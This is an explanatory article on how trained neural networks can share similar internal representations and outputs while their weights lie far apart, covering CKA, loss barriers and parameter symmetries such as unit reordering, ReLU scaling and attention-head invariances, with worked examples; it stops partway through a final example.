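# Why two trained networks can have similar representations and distant weights

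## What does it mean for two networks to be alike or far apart?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A second network trained from a different random start usually does the task about as well as the first and gives nearly the same answers, but its weights are very different.

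In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, on web text eight times, each with a different seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. They then compared the finished models in pairs. The pairs scored between 0.88 and 0.99 on a standard measure of how similarly two networks arrange their inputs internally, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet blending the weights of two of these models gave a far worse model. At some point between the two sets of weights, the loss, which is the measure of prediction error that training is meant to lower, rose from about 3.2 to about 8.1.

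How we define "the same network" matters in practice. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) study whether the same explanation describes how two models do a task, because an explanation of a small model could then also apply to a large one. People who merge models by averaging their weights need the models to be alike in a different way. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Butterfly Effect* that similar internal activity does not guarantee that averaging will work.

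### A network and its parts

Most networks are chains of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases) and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice for that function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In symbols, layer $l$ computes

$$h^{(l)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right),$$

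where $h^{(0)}$ is the input. Each entry of $h^{(l)}$ is the activation of one unit, or neuron. The last layer produces the outputs. In a classifier these are one probability per class, and a language model is in effect a classifier whose classes are the possible next pieces of text.

This gives three places to compare two networks:

- **Weight space.** Write all the weights and biases as one long vector $\theta$. The network is then a single point in a space with as many dimensions as it has weights, 124 million in the case of GPT-2.
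- **Representations.** Feed the network $N$ probe inputs and record the activations of one layer with $D$ units. The result is a matrix $X$ with a row for each input and a column for each unit.
- **Function space.** Record the outputs on the probe inputs instead. Strictly, a function includes its values on every possible input, so a finite set of probes is always a sample of it.

### Distance between weights

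The usual measure in weight space is the Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between the two points:

$$d(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \lVert \theta_1-\theta_2 \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\theta_{1,i}-\theta_{2,i})^2}.$$

Its companion is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which does not depend on their lengths:

$$\cos(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \frac{\theta_1 \cdot \theta_2}{\lVert\theta_1\rVert\,\lVert\theta_2\rVert}.$$

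A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means they are at a right angle. In a space of millions of dimensions, two vectors with independent random entries centered on zero are almost always close to a right angle, and if they have equal length, the distance between them is about 1.4 times that length. Two networks with unrelated starting weights are therefore normally far apart before training.

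Both measures compare each weight in one network with the weight in the same position in the other. They therefore require two networks of the same architecture, and they depend on the arbitrary numbering of the units. In *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, Kutomanov (2026) argues that comparing the parameters of ReLU networks directly does not reliably measure functional similarity, because some changes to the weights leave every output the same.

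A raw distance also has no natural scale. Speck and Shepard therefore divide it by the distance between runs from different seeds, so a value of 235 becomes 44% of what a change of seed produces. Even then, the ratio between distance in weights and distance in behavior is not constant. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) tracked both distances and found that their ratio changed strikingly during training. Between successive passes through the data, the two distances were negatively correlated for most of the run.

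### Distance between functions

Outputs are easier to compare, because the first output means the same class in both networks. The simplest measure is disagreement, the share of probe inputs on which the two networks choose different classes:

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : \hat{c}_1(x_i) \neq \hat{c}_2(x_i)\,\}.$$

In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to sort elliptic curves (a family of equations from number theory) into two classes. Pairs of these networks gave the same answer on 99.2% of test curves on average, and every pair agreed on at least 98.8%.

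The two functions are close, but some of the 99.2% agreement comes from both networks being good at the task. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) notes that two networks can disagree on at most the sum of their error rates. Konda's networks are each wrong on roughly 0.9% of curves, so they could disagree on at most about 1.8%, and they actually disagree on 0.8%. With two classes, exactly one network is wrong whenever they disagree, so these rates imply that the networks share roughly half their mistakes.

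Disagreement also discards confidence. Suppose one network gives two classes the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both choose the first class, so disagreement is zero. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities themselves:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For the example, it is 0.23 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two networks gives 0.31, so KL divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the strict sense. Researchers average it over the probe inputs. For a symmetric score, they often measure the KL divergence of each network's distribution from the average of the two distributions, then take the mean of the two results, which gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

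All of these numbers depend on the inputs used to compute them. *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (2023) writes the distance as $D(\theta_0,\theta_1,p_{\text{data}})$, with the data distribution as an argument. Easy inputs can make two networks look closer than they are, and inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal differences, as Klabunde and colleagues warn.

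### Similarity between representations

Hidden units lack the fixed labels that outputs have, so unit 7 in one network has no particular relation to unit 7 in another. Subtracting one network's activation matrix from the other's is therefore of little use. We can instead compare how each network relates the inputs to one another. For example, a network's activations for two photographs of dogs may lie close together and far from its activations for a truck. We can describe that pattern without identifying or numbering the units.

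The representational similarity matrix (RSM) records the pattern. First subtract from each column of $X$ its mean, so that every unit has an average activation of zero over the probes. Then take the inner product of every pair of rows:

$$K = XX^{\top}, \qquad K_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j.$$

The RSM has one row and one column per input, so two networks with layers of different widths still give matrices of the same size. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing two such matrices with centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For centered representations $X$ and $Y$, the linear version is

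$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two RSMs. CKA is therefore a cosine too: write each RSM as one long vector and take the cosine of the angle between them. It runs from 0 to 1.

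Rotating or reflecting a representation preserves its inner products, so CKA doesn't change. Swapping units is a special case of this. Multiplying every activation by the same number doesn't change CKA either, because the denominator cancels the factor. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that a score unchanged by every invertible linear map is useless once a layer has at least as many units as there are probe inputs, because it then gives the same value for every full-rank representation. They also observed that the directions of large variation are consistent across networks, which such a score would ignore. CKA has its own weaknesses, and a high value is evidence only of similar geometry on the probe inputs.

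### A rotation by 90 degrees

Even in a layer with two units, two networks can have completely different activations and a CKA of exactly 1. For example, network B's activations on four inputs could be network A's rotated by 90 degrees, so that $(a,b)$ becomes $(-b,a)$.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Inner product of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | 0 |
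| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 |

Every activation vector in A is at a right angle to its counterpart in B, so the cosine is 0 for all four inputs. But the inner products within each network are the same. Inputs 1 and 2 have an inner product of −4 in both networks, inputs 3 and 4 have −1, and inputs 1 and 3 have 0. The two RSMs are therefore identical. In the CKA formula, $\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2$ is 68 and each factor in the denominator is $\sqrt{68}$, so CKA is 68/68 = 1.

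The next layer can undo the rotation. Suppose a unit in A's next layer has weights (3, 1) and computes $3a+b$. Give the corresponding unit in B the weights (−1, 3). On B's activations it computes $(-1)(-b)+3a$, which is also $3a+b$. Both units compute 6 for input 1 and 1 for input 3, and all later layers of the two networks can be identical. Yet the weight vectors (3, 1) and (−1, 3) are at a right angle. Kornblith and colleagues give the general rule that the output does not change if an invertible matrix transforms the activations and its inverse transforms the weights applied to them.

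The example assumes that the previous layer can produce B's activations, but this depends on that layer's nonlinear function. A ReLU layer, for instance, never outputs the negative numbers in the table, so real networks allow fewer exact changes of this kind than the arithmetic does.

Speck and Shepard found much the same combination in their language models. Between seeds, CKA was high in every layer, while the median cosine between raw activations was between −0.0004 and 0.0042. They describe the networks as computing nearly the same thing in an essentially rotated coordinate system. The results fit that description, but would also fit a reordering of the units with no other rotation, and networks with a CKA of 0.88 can still differ in real ways.

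### Principal component analysis

The same four points can illustrate principal component analysis (PCA), which summarizes a cloud of points in many dimensions. PCA moves the center of the cloud to zero and finds the direction along which the points spread out most, as measured by variance. This direction is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at a right angle to the first, and so on. Each component explains a share of the total variance. In network A, the squared coordinates add up to 8 along the first unit and 2 along the second, so the first component lies along the first unit and explains 80% of the variance. In network B, the first component lies along the second unit and also explains 80%. Kornblith and colleagues plotted test images on the first two components of the same layer in two networks with different random starts, and the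 two plots looked alike. PCA can also be applied to whole networks, with each network as a point in weight space and the components as directions in that space.

### The loss barrier

One more measure involves both the weights and the loss. Draw the straight line between two weight vectors, and at each point on it build the network with those blended weights. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along the way, above the line that joins the two end losses:

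$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) - \alpha L(\theta_1) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\Big].$$

Two trained networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is about zero. A basin is a region of low loss in which a straight line between any two points has a barrier of about zero. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) defined linear mode connectivity using classification error instead of loss, and treated a rise of under two percentage points as zero. Researchers test a limited number of blends, 30 for Frankle and colleagues and 21 for Speck and Shepard, so they could miss a very narrow spike.

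Kwok and colleagues list the barrier among their measures of functional similarity. That label is misleading, because the barrier describes the networks on the path between the two being compared, rather than those two themselves. For example, suppose a network computes $f(x) = a\,b\,x$, with the target $f(x)=x$ and the loss $(1-ab)^2$. The settings $a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$ give the same function and a loss of zero. Halfway between them, $a=b=0$, so the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is 1. The barrier is therefore 1, although the distance between the functions is zero.

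The same is true of Konda's full-size transformers. Konda measured the barrier as the drop in accuracy from 100%, which for these networks is within about 0.01 of the drop from the endpoints' accuracy. Across the 1,225 pairs, the barrier ranged from 0.18 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.56. No pair was linearly mode connected, but every pair agreed on more than 98.8% of the test curves. A low barrier does not establish that two networks give the same outputs either. Loss is an average, so two networks with the same loss can make errors on different inputs, even when every network on the line between them performs well.

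### Three ways of drifting apart

People say that networks "drift apart" in training about three different situations, and the measures behave differently in each.

*Networks from different seeds* have no common starting point. In the GPT-2 runs, the distance between seeds barely changed in the second half of training, from 534.7 at the midpoint to 532.9 at the end. The ratios that Speck and Shepard report imply that it was already roughly 350 by step 299 of 9,536. Most of the separation was therefore present at the start or developed early in training.

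*Copies of one network* begin at the same point and literally drift apart. Speck and Shepard also reran each seed, replacing a single row of text in a batch of 256 at step 200. The two copies were identical to the last bit up to that step. In one version of the experiment, the distance between them was 1.4 by step 249, 8.7 by step 299 and 237 at the end. Frankle and colleagues separate their copies by giving them different data orders, and Kwok and colleagues do it by slightly changing the weights of one copy.

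The finished GPT-2 models allow a direct comparison of these two situations:

| Measure at the end of training | Different seeds | Copies that differ in one row of one batch |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between weights | 532.9 | 235.0 |
| Loss barrier | 4.93 | 0.15 |
| CKA, range over layers | 0.88 to 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Cosine between raw activations | about 0 | 0.82 to 0.96 |

The copies end up almost half as far apart as unrelated networks, but the barrier between them is about 33 times lower. The CKA ranges in the two columns overlap, so CKA hardly separates copies from unrelated networks. The cosine between raw activations separates them sharply, because copies inherit the same numbering of units and mostly keep it. Weight distance alone, or CKA alone, would not show how different the two cases are.

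A single network can also move away from its own earlier state after its performance has settled. This is measured by comparing checkpoints, saved copies of the weights from different moments of one run. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* reports that test error leveled off at around epoch 60 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while the network kept moving in both weight space and function space. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, using canonical correlation, which finds matching directions in two sets of activations. Many of the correlations kept changing well after performance had converged, and they suggest that the directions involved are noise the task does not need. Canonical correlation gives the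 same result under any invertible linear map of the activations, so a rotation of the layer cannot explain these changes.

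## Which changes to the weights leave the function the same?

Many changes to a network's weights have no effect on its function, so some of the distance between two weight vectors can be meaningless. A change that leaves the output exactly the same for every input is called a parameter symmetry. Most parameter symmetries change one layer's weights and compensate by changing the next layer's.

Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, and multiply $W_1$ and $b_1$ by an invertible matrix $A$. For some nonlinear functions and some choices of $A$, there is an invertible matrix $B$ such that $\sigma(Az)=B\,\sigma(z)$ for every $z$. Multiplying $W_2$ by $B^{-1}$ then restores the original function:

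$$W_2B^{-1}\,\sigma(AW_1x+Ab_1)+b_2=W_2B^{-1}B\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2=f(x).$$

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys which matrices work for common nonlinear functions. If the layer has no nonlinear function, any invertible $A$ works. With ReLU, $A$ can reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. With tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, $A$ can reorder the units and flip their signs. The same step works for any two neighboring layers of a deeper network.

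### Reordering the hidden units

Hidden units have no natural order. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector, then $\sigma(Pz)=P\sigma(z)$ for any activation function $\sigma$ applied to each entry separately. The weights $PW_1$, $Pb_1$ and $W_2P^{\top}$ therefore give the same function as $W_1$, $b_1$ and $W_2$. Each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, and only its index changes.

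A layer of $n$ units has $n!=n(n-1)\cdots1$ orderings, which is 2 for two units, 3,628,800 for ten and about $3.86\times10^{215}$ for 128. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) uses the figure for 128 units to show how much a raw count of weights overstates the variety of functions. In a deep network without shortcuts between layers, each layer's order is independent of the others, so the total number of orderings is the product of the layers' factorials.

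Shortcut connections reduce the number of possible reorderings. In a residual network, a block adds its input to its output, so the coordinates of both must be in the same order. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, built a program that traces a network's code and finds the groups of coordinates that can be reordered independently. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 20 convolutional layers but only 12 such groups. The 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 has 301 groups: one with 768 coordinates, 288 with 64 and 12 with 3,072. Multiplying the factorials of the group sizes gives more than $10^{140{,}000}$ weight settings for the same language model.

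Reordering a network's hidden units preserves the length of its weight vector, so all the reordered copies lie on a sphere around the origin, but they can still be far apart. If a layer's weights resemble independent random numbers centered on zero, a randomly reordered copy is about as far from the original as an unrelated set of random weights. Two trained networks with distant weights can therefore compute exactly the same function, although the distance does not show that they do.

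### Scaling and sign flips

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by the same number: $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z)=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. So if we multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ and divide its outgoing weights by $\alpha$, the network's function stays the same. Each hidden unit can have a different $\alpha$. In a convolutional network, each channel has a single $\alpha$ because all positions in an image share the channel's weights.

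Unlike reordering, scaling is continuous, so the equivalent settings for each unit form a smooth curve. As $\alpha$ grows, the weights move arbitrarily far from where they started, so two ReLU networks with the same function can have weights any distance apart.

Because $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$, flipping the sign of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together leaves its contribution unchanged. A layer of $n$ units has $2^n$ sign patterns and $n!$ orderings, so it has $2^n\,n!$ equivalent settings, about 3.7 billion for ten units. GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU used in GPT-2, allows neither scaling nor sign flips. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists only reordering for layers that use GELU.

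Some scalings need no compensating change in the next layer. Batch normalization subtracts a unit's mean over a batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation, so multiplying the unit's incoming weights by any positive number leaves its normalized output the same.

### A network with six weights

A network with two hidden units and no biases computes the function $f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. The first unit has incoming weights (1, 0) and output weight 2. The second has incoming weights (0, 1) and output weight 1. Listing the four incoming weights and then the two output weights gives the vector (1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1), whose length is $\sqrt7\approx2.65$.

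| Version of the network | Weight vector | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1) | 0 |
| Hidden units swapped | (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 2) | $\sqrt6\approx2.45$ |
| First unit: incoming weights × 10, output weight ÷ 10 | (10, 0, 0, 1, 0.2, 1) | $\sqrt{84.24}\approx9.18$ |

All three vectors give the same function. The swap changes each of the six numbers by 1, which moves the vector by almost its own length. The scaling changes only two numbers, by 9 and 1.8, but moves the vector by more than three times its length.

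The swap also creates a loss barrier. Halfway between the original and the swapped network, both hidden units have incoming weights (0.5, 0.5) and output weight 1.5, so the blended network computes $1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$. For the input (1, −1), the original and swapped networks both output 2, but the blended network outputs 0.

The two changes affect the hidden activations differently. On the four probe inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), swapping the units exchanges the two columns of the activation matrix, and CKA between the original and the swapped network is 1. Scaling the first unit by 10 makes its column dominate, and CKA with the original falls to 0.71. Scaling both units by 10 would keep CKA at 1.

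### Redundant units

Networks with more units than they need have further symmetries. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogs them for networks with one hidden layer.

Two units with the same incoming weights and bias always have the same activation, so only the sum of their output weights affects the function. In the example above, two copies of the first unit could have output weights 0.5 and 1.5, or 102 and −100. If the output weights of such a group add up to zero, the group has no effect on the output, and its shared incoming weights can take any value. The simplest case is a single unit with an output weight of zero. If the example network had a third unit computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(5x_1-3x_2)$ with output weight 0, its activations would be part of the hidden representation and would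 count in CKA, but they would not affect the output.

ReLU networks have another symmetry, which comes from the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z.$$

Flipping the incoming weights and bias of unit $i$, while keeping its output weight $a_i$, lowers the output by $a_i(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$. Across a group of units, these linear terms can cancel. Theiss and colleagues give the example of a tent-shaped function, which rises from 0 at $x=-1$ to 1 at $x=0$ and falls back to 0 at $x=1$:

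$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Flipping all three units lowers the output by $(x+1)-2x+(x-1)=0$, so the flipped network computes the same tent. Reordering and positive scaling cannot turn the original network into the flipped one, because the incoming weights are all positive in the original and all negative after the flip. The hidden activations also differ considerably. At $x=2$, where the tent is flat, they change from 3, 2 and 1 to three zeros.

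For a network with one output, a flip of this kind requires $\sum_i a_iw_i=0$ over the group. Changing the output bias can cancel any constant that remains. Weights drawn at random satisfy the condition with probability zero, so such flips are exceptional. A more common case is a unit that has no effect on the output. For example, a ReLU unit outputs zero on all the data if its input is always negative there.

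### Attention heads

A transformer represents each token, or piece of text, as a vector. Its attention heads let each token draw on information from other tokens. For tokens $m$ and $n$ with row vectors $x_m$ and $x_n$, a head computes the score

$$s_{mn}=(x_mW^Q)(x_nW^K)^{\top}=x_m\,W^Q(W^K)^{\top}x_n^{\top},$$

usually divided by a constant. The two factors are called the query and the key. The softmax function turns token $m$'s scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to average the values $x_nW^V$ and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W^O$.

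The attention score depends on $W^Q$ and $W^K$ only through the product $W^Q(W^K)^{\top}$. For any invertible matrix $U$ of the right size, replacing $W^Q$ with $W^QU$ and $W^K$ with $W^K(U^{-1})^{\top}$ leaves this product unchanged, because $W^QUU^{-1}(W^K)^{\top} = W^Q(W^K)^{\top}$. Similarly, replacing $W^V$ with $W^VV$ and $W^O$ with $V^{-1}W^O$ preserves the product $W^VW^O$ for any invertible $V$. Both pairs allow a much wider range of changes than a ReLU layer does, because there is no nonlinear function between the two matrices.

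GPT-2's heads have 64 dimensions, so each $U$ and each $V$ contains 4,096 free numbers. Across its 144 heads, this gives 1.18 million directions in which the weights can move without changing the function, equal to about 4% of the number of attention weights. If each layer had a single head of full width, the share would be half. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) makes the general point that dividing attention among several heads lowers the rank of each query-key product, and so leaves less of the weights undetermined. Sharing keys among several query heads, as many newer models do, reduces the freedom further.

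The type of position encoding also affects which changes leave the function the same. Many current models use rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this puts a rotation matrix between $W^Q$ and $(W^K)^{\top}$, so a matrix $U$ cancels only if it commutes with all these rotations. $U$ can then only rotate each pair of coordinates by one angle and scale it by one factor. In a 64-dimensional head, that leaves 64 free numbers in $U$ instead of 4,096. The rotations don't restrict $V$. GPT-2 adds its position vectors to the token vectors before the first layer, which doesn't change the attention formula or restrict $U$.

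Three smaller symmetries complete the list for attention. A layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so reordering them leaves the function the same. Each layer of GPT-2 has $12!\approx479$ million such orderings. Theus and colleagues point out that a head can be replaced by two copies of it whose value-output products are $\alpha W^VW^O$ and $(1-\alpha)W^VW^O$, just as a unit can be duplicated. Kozyra and Bronstein note that the bias added to the keys can take any value without changing the function. Changing it adds the same number to all of a token's scores, and softmax depends only on the differences between them.

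### The residual stream

Transformer blocks pass information along a shared vector, the residual stream. Each block reads a normalized copy of the stream and adds its result back to the stream. In many models the normalization step is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates.

Multiplying a vector by a rotation or reflection matrix $O$ does not change its length, so $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(zO)=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z)\,O$. Suppose we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $O$ on the right, including the one that turns tokens into vectors, and every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream by $O^{\top}$ on the left. A block then receives $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z)\,O\,O^{\top}W=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z)\,W$, as before, so the stream is rotated but everything inside the blocks is the same. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Because a rotation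 mixes the coordinates, we must first multiply these scales into the matrices that follow.

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Most rotations fail here, because subtracting the mean removes one particular direction, the one in which all coordinates are equal. Theus and colleagues get around this by rewriting LayerNorm. For a vector with $D$ coordinates, a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned offset $\beta$,

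$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(z)=\sqrt D\;\frac{zM}{\lVert zM\rVert}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)+\beta,\qquad M=I-\tfrac1D\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the column vector of ones and multiplying by $M$ subtracts the mean. Two steps reduce this to the simpler case:

1. Multiply $M$ into every matrix and bias that writes to the stream. All contributions then have a mean of zero, so the stream does too, and no subtraction is necessary.
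2. Multiply $\sqrt D\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ into the matrices that read from the stream, and move the effect of $\beta$ into their biases.

Folding LayerNorm's mean subtraction, scale and shift into the neighboring weights and biases leaves only the division by the vector's length, which is RMSNorm up to a constant. The converted network computes the same function, and any rotation of its hidden vectors preserves that function if the weights are rotated to match. If LayerNorm stays in place, a rotation can preserve the function exactly only if it preserves the direction in which all coordinates are equal.

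Speck and Shepard described GPT-2 networks trained from different seeds as working in rotated coordinate systems. Rotating the residual stream can leave the function exactly the same, but inside the feed-forward layers, because of GELU, only reordering the neurons does.

### What happens to the hidden activations

The symmetries differ in how they affect a representation. The last column of the table gives the CKA between a network and its transformed copy.

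| Symmetry | Amount of freedom | Hidden activations | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving output weight between existing duplicate units | one number per output for each extra copy | unchanged | 1 |
| Scaling weights before batch normalization | one positive number per unit | unchanged after normalization | 1 |
| Reordering units or heads | $n!$ orderings | reordered | 1 |
| Sign flips with tanh | $2^n$ patterns | reflected | 1 |
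| Rotating the residual stream | any rotation or reflection | rotated | 1 |
| Positive scaling with ReLU | one positive number per unit | reweighted | can change |
| Changing the incoming weights of units that cancel | all of their shared incoming weights | some columns replaced | can change |
| Flipping a group of ReLU units | exceptional weights only | some columns replaced | can change |
| Invertible maps inside attention | two matrices per head | queries, keys and values mixed and stretched; head output unchanged | can change for queries, keys and values |

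Only the symmetries in the last four rows can alter the representational similarity matrix, and Theiss and colleagues prove how much they can alter it. A CKA below 1 therefore does not prove that two networks compute different functions.

### Distance between orbits

The set of all weight settings that symmetries can reach from a given one is its symmetry orbit. For the six-weight network, scaling and swapping produce the settings

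$$(\alpha,\,0,\,0,\,\beta,\,2/\alpha,\,1/\beta)\quad\text{and}\quad(0,\,\beta,\,\alpha,\,0,\,1/\beta,\,2/\alpha),\qquad \alpha,\beta>0.$$

These weight settings form two separate two-dimensional surfaces in a six-dimensional space. At any point on either surface, two independent directions run along the surface and leave the function unchanged, while the other four change it. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, call movement along the orbit vertical and the rest horizontal. At least for small steps, only horizontal movement changes the function. They argue that the natural space for such networks is the quotient space, in which each orbit counts as one point.

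This suggests measuring the distance between two orbits in place of the distance between two points. For reordering alone, the definition is simple:

$$d_{\text{orbit}}(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\min_{P}\,\lVert\theta_1-P\theta_2\rVert,$$

where $P$ runs over all allowed reorderings. It is enough to reorder one of the two networks, because applying the same reordering to both does not change their distance. The original network and its swapped copy have an orbit distance of 0. For large layers nobody can try all $n!$ orderings, so algorithms search for a good match, and any match they find gives an upper limit on the true minimum.

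Scaling makes the definition fail. The function $g(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ is different from $f$, and their weight vectors differ only in one entry, which is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so they are a distance of 2 apart. Dividing the second unit's incoming weights by 100 in both networks and multiplying its output weight by 100 changes neither function, but the entries become 0.01 and −0.01, and the distance falls to 0.02. Larger factors bring it arbitrarily close to zero, so the distance between the two orbits is zero even though the functions differ.

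One solution is to choose a standard member of each orbit before comparing. This can be done by scaling each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have the same length, which also makes the whole weight vector as short as scaling allows. In the six-weight example, the original version (1 and 2) and the rescaled one (10 and 0.2) both end up with incoming weights $(\sqrt2,0)$ and output weight $\sqrt2$ for the first unit, so the two versions coincide. $f$ and $g$ remain a distance of 2 apart.

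Dong and Cheng instead measure a small step in weight space by how much it changes the outputs on a sample of inputs, so movement along an orbit has length zero. They have to exclude points where a unit has no effect or two units coincide, because there the weights can move in additional directions without changing the function, and the quotient space is no longer smooth.

### Directions that the training data leave free

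Weights can also differ in ways that change the function but not its outputs on the training data. The simplest case is a linear model with more weights than data points. Let $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and let the only training example be the input (1, 1) with the target 2. Every pair of weights with $w_1+w_2=2$ fits this example perfectly, including (1, 1), (3, −1) and (101, −99). On the input (1, 0), these three models output 1, 3 and 101.

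Suppose the rows of a matrix $X$ are the $N$ training inputs and the vector $y$ contains the targets. If $w$ fits the data, so that $Xw=y$, then $w+v$ also fits for every $v$ with $Xv=0$. With $D$ weights, there are at least $D-N$ linearly independent choices of $v$, so a model with 1,000 weights and 100 training examples has at least 900.

Gradient descent, the basic training method, never moves the weights along these directions. For squared error, the gradient is proportional to $X^{\top}(Xw-y)$, a combination of training inputs, so it is perpendicular to every such $v$. In the example, training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and training from (4, 0) ends at (3, −1). Both runs fit the data, but training does not change the part of their initial difference that lies along these directions.

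The starting weights also partly determine where each unit of a ReLU network ends up on its scaling orbit, although this position doesn't affect the function. Deng and colleagues recall that training in very small steps preserves, for each unit, the difference between the squared lengths of its incoming and outgoing weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, counteracts the influence of the starting weights in both cases. It shrinks the unconstrained part of a linear model toward zero and pushes ReLU units toward the balanced form.

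An exact symmetry leaves the network's output the same for every input, even random noise. Moving the weights in an unconstrained direction may preserve the outputs only for inputs near the data, so testing the network on unusual inputs can distinguish the two. For example, if a corner pixel is black in every training and test image, the weights attached to it can take any value without affecting the measured outputs, but they still matter for an image in which that pixel is white.

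Zhao and colleagues use the term data-dependent symmetry for changes that preserve the outputs on a particular set of inputs. They also distinguish changes that preserve only the loss. For example, some training methods use a loss that depends only on the inner products between a network's outputs for pairs of inputs. Rotating all the outputs leaves such a loss the same but changes the function. Every exact symmetry of the function also preserves the loss and the outputs on any data set, but a change that preserves the loss, or the outputs on a particular data set, may still change the function.

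### For which networks is the list complete?

A complete list of symmetries connects any two weight settings that compute the same function. A comparison based on an incomplete list can miss that two networks compute the same function, because no combination of the listed symmetries turns one network's weights into the other's.

Zhao and colleagues cite proofs by Sussmann (1992) and by Fefferman and Markel (1993) that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same architecture and differ only by reordered units and sign flips. For Gaussian radial basis function networks, whose units respond to the distance between the input and a center, reordering alone accounts for the difference.

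ReLU networks are harder. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, settles the case of one hidden layer. Besides reordering, scaling and the symmetries of redundant units, only one further class exists, and it comes from the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$. Arbitrarily close to any weight setting there is another for which reordering and scaling are the whole story. Ramakrishnan also gives a counterexample to an earlier lemma about when this is so. The functions

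$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2-1)-6$$

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2+2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+1)-10$$

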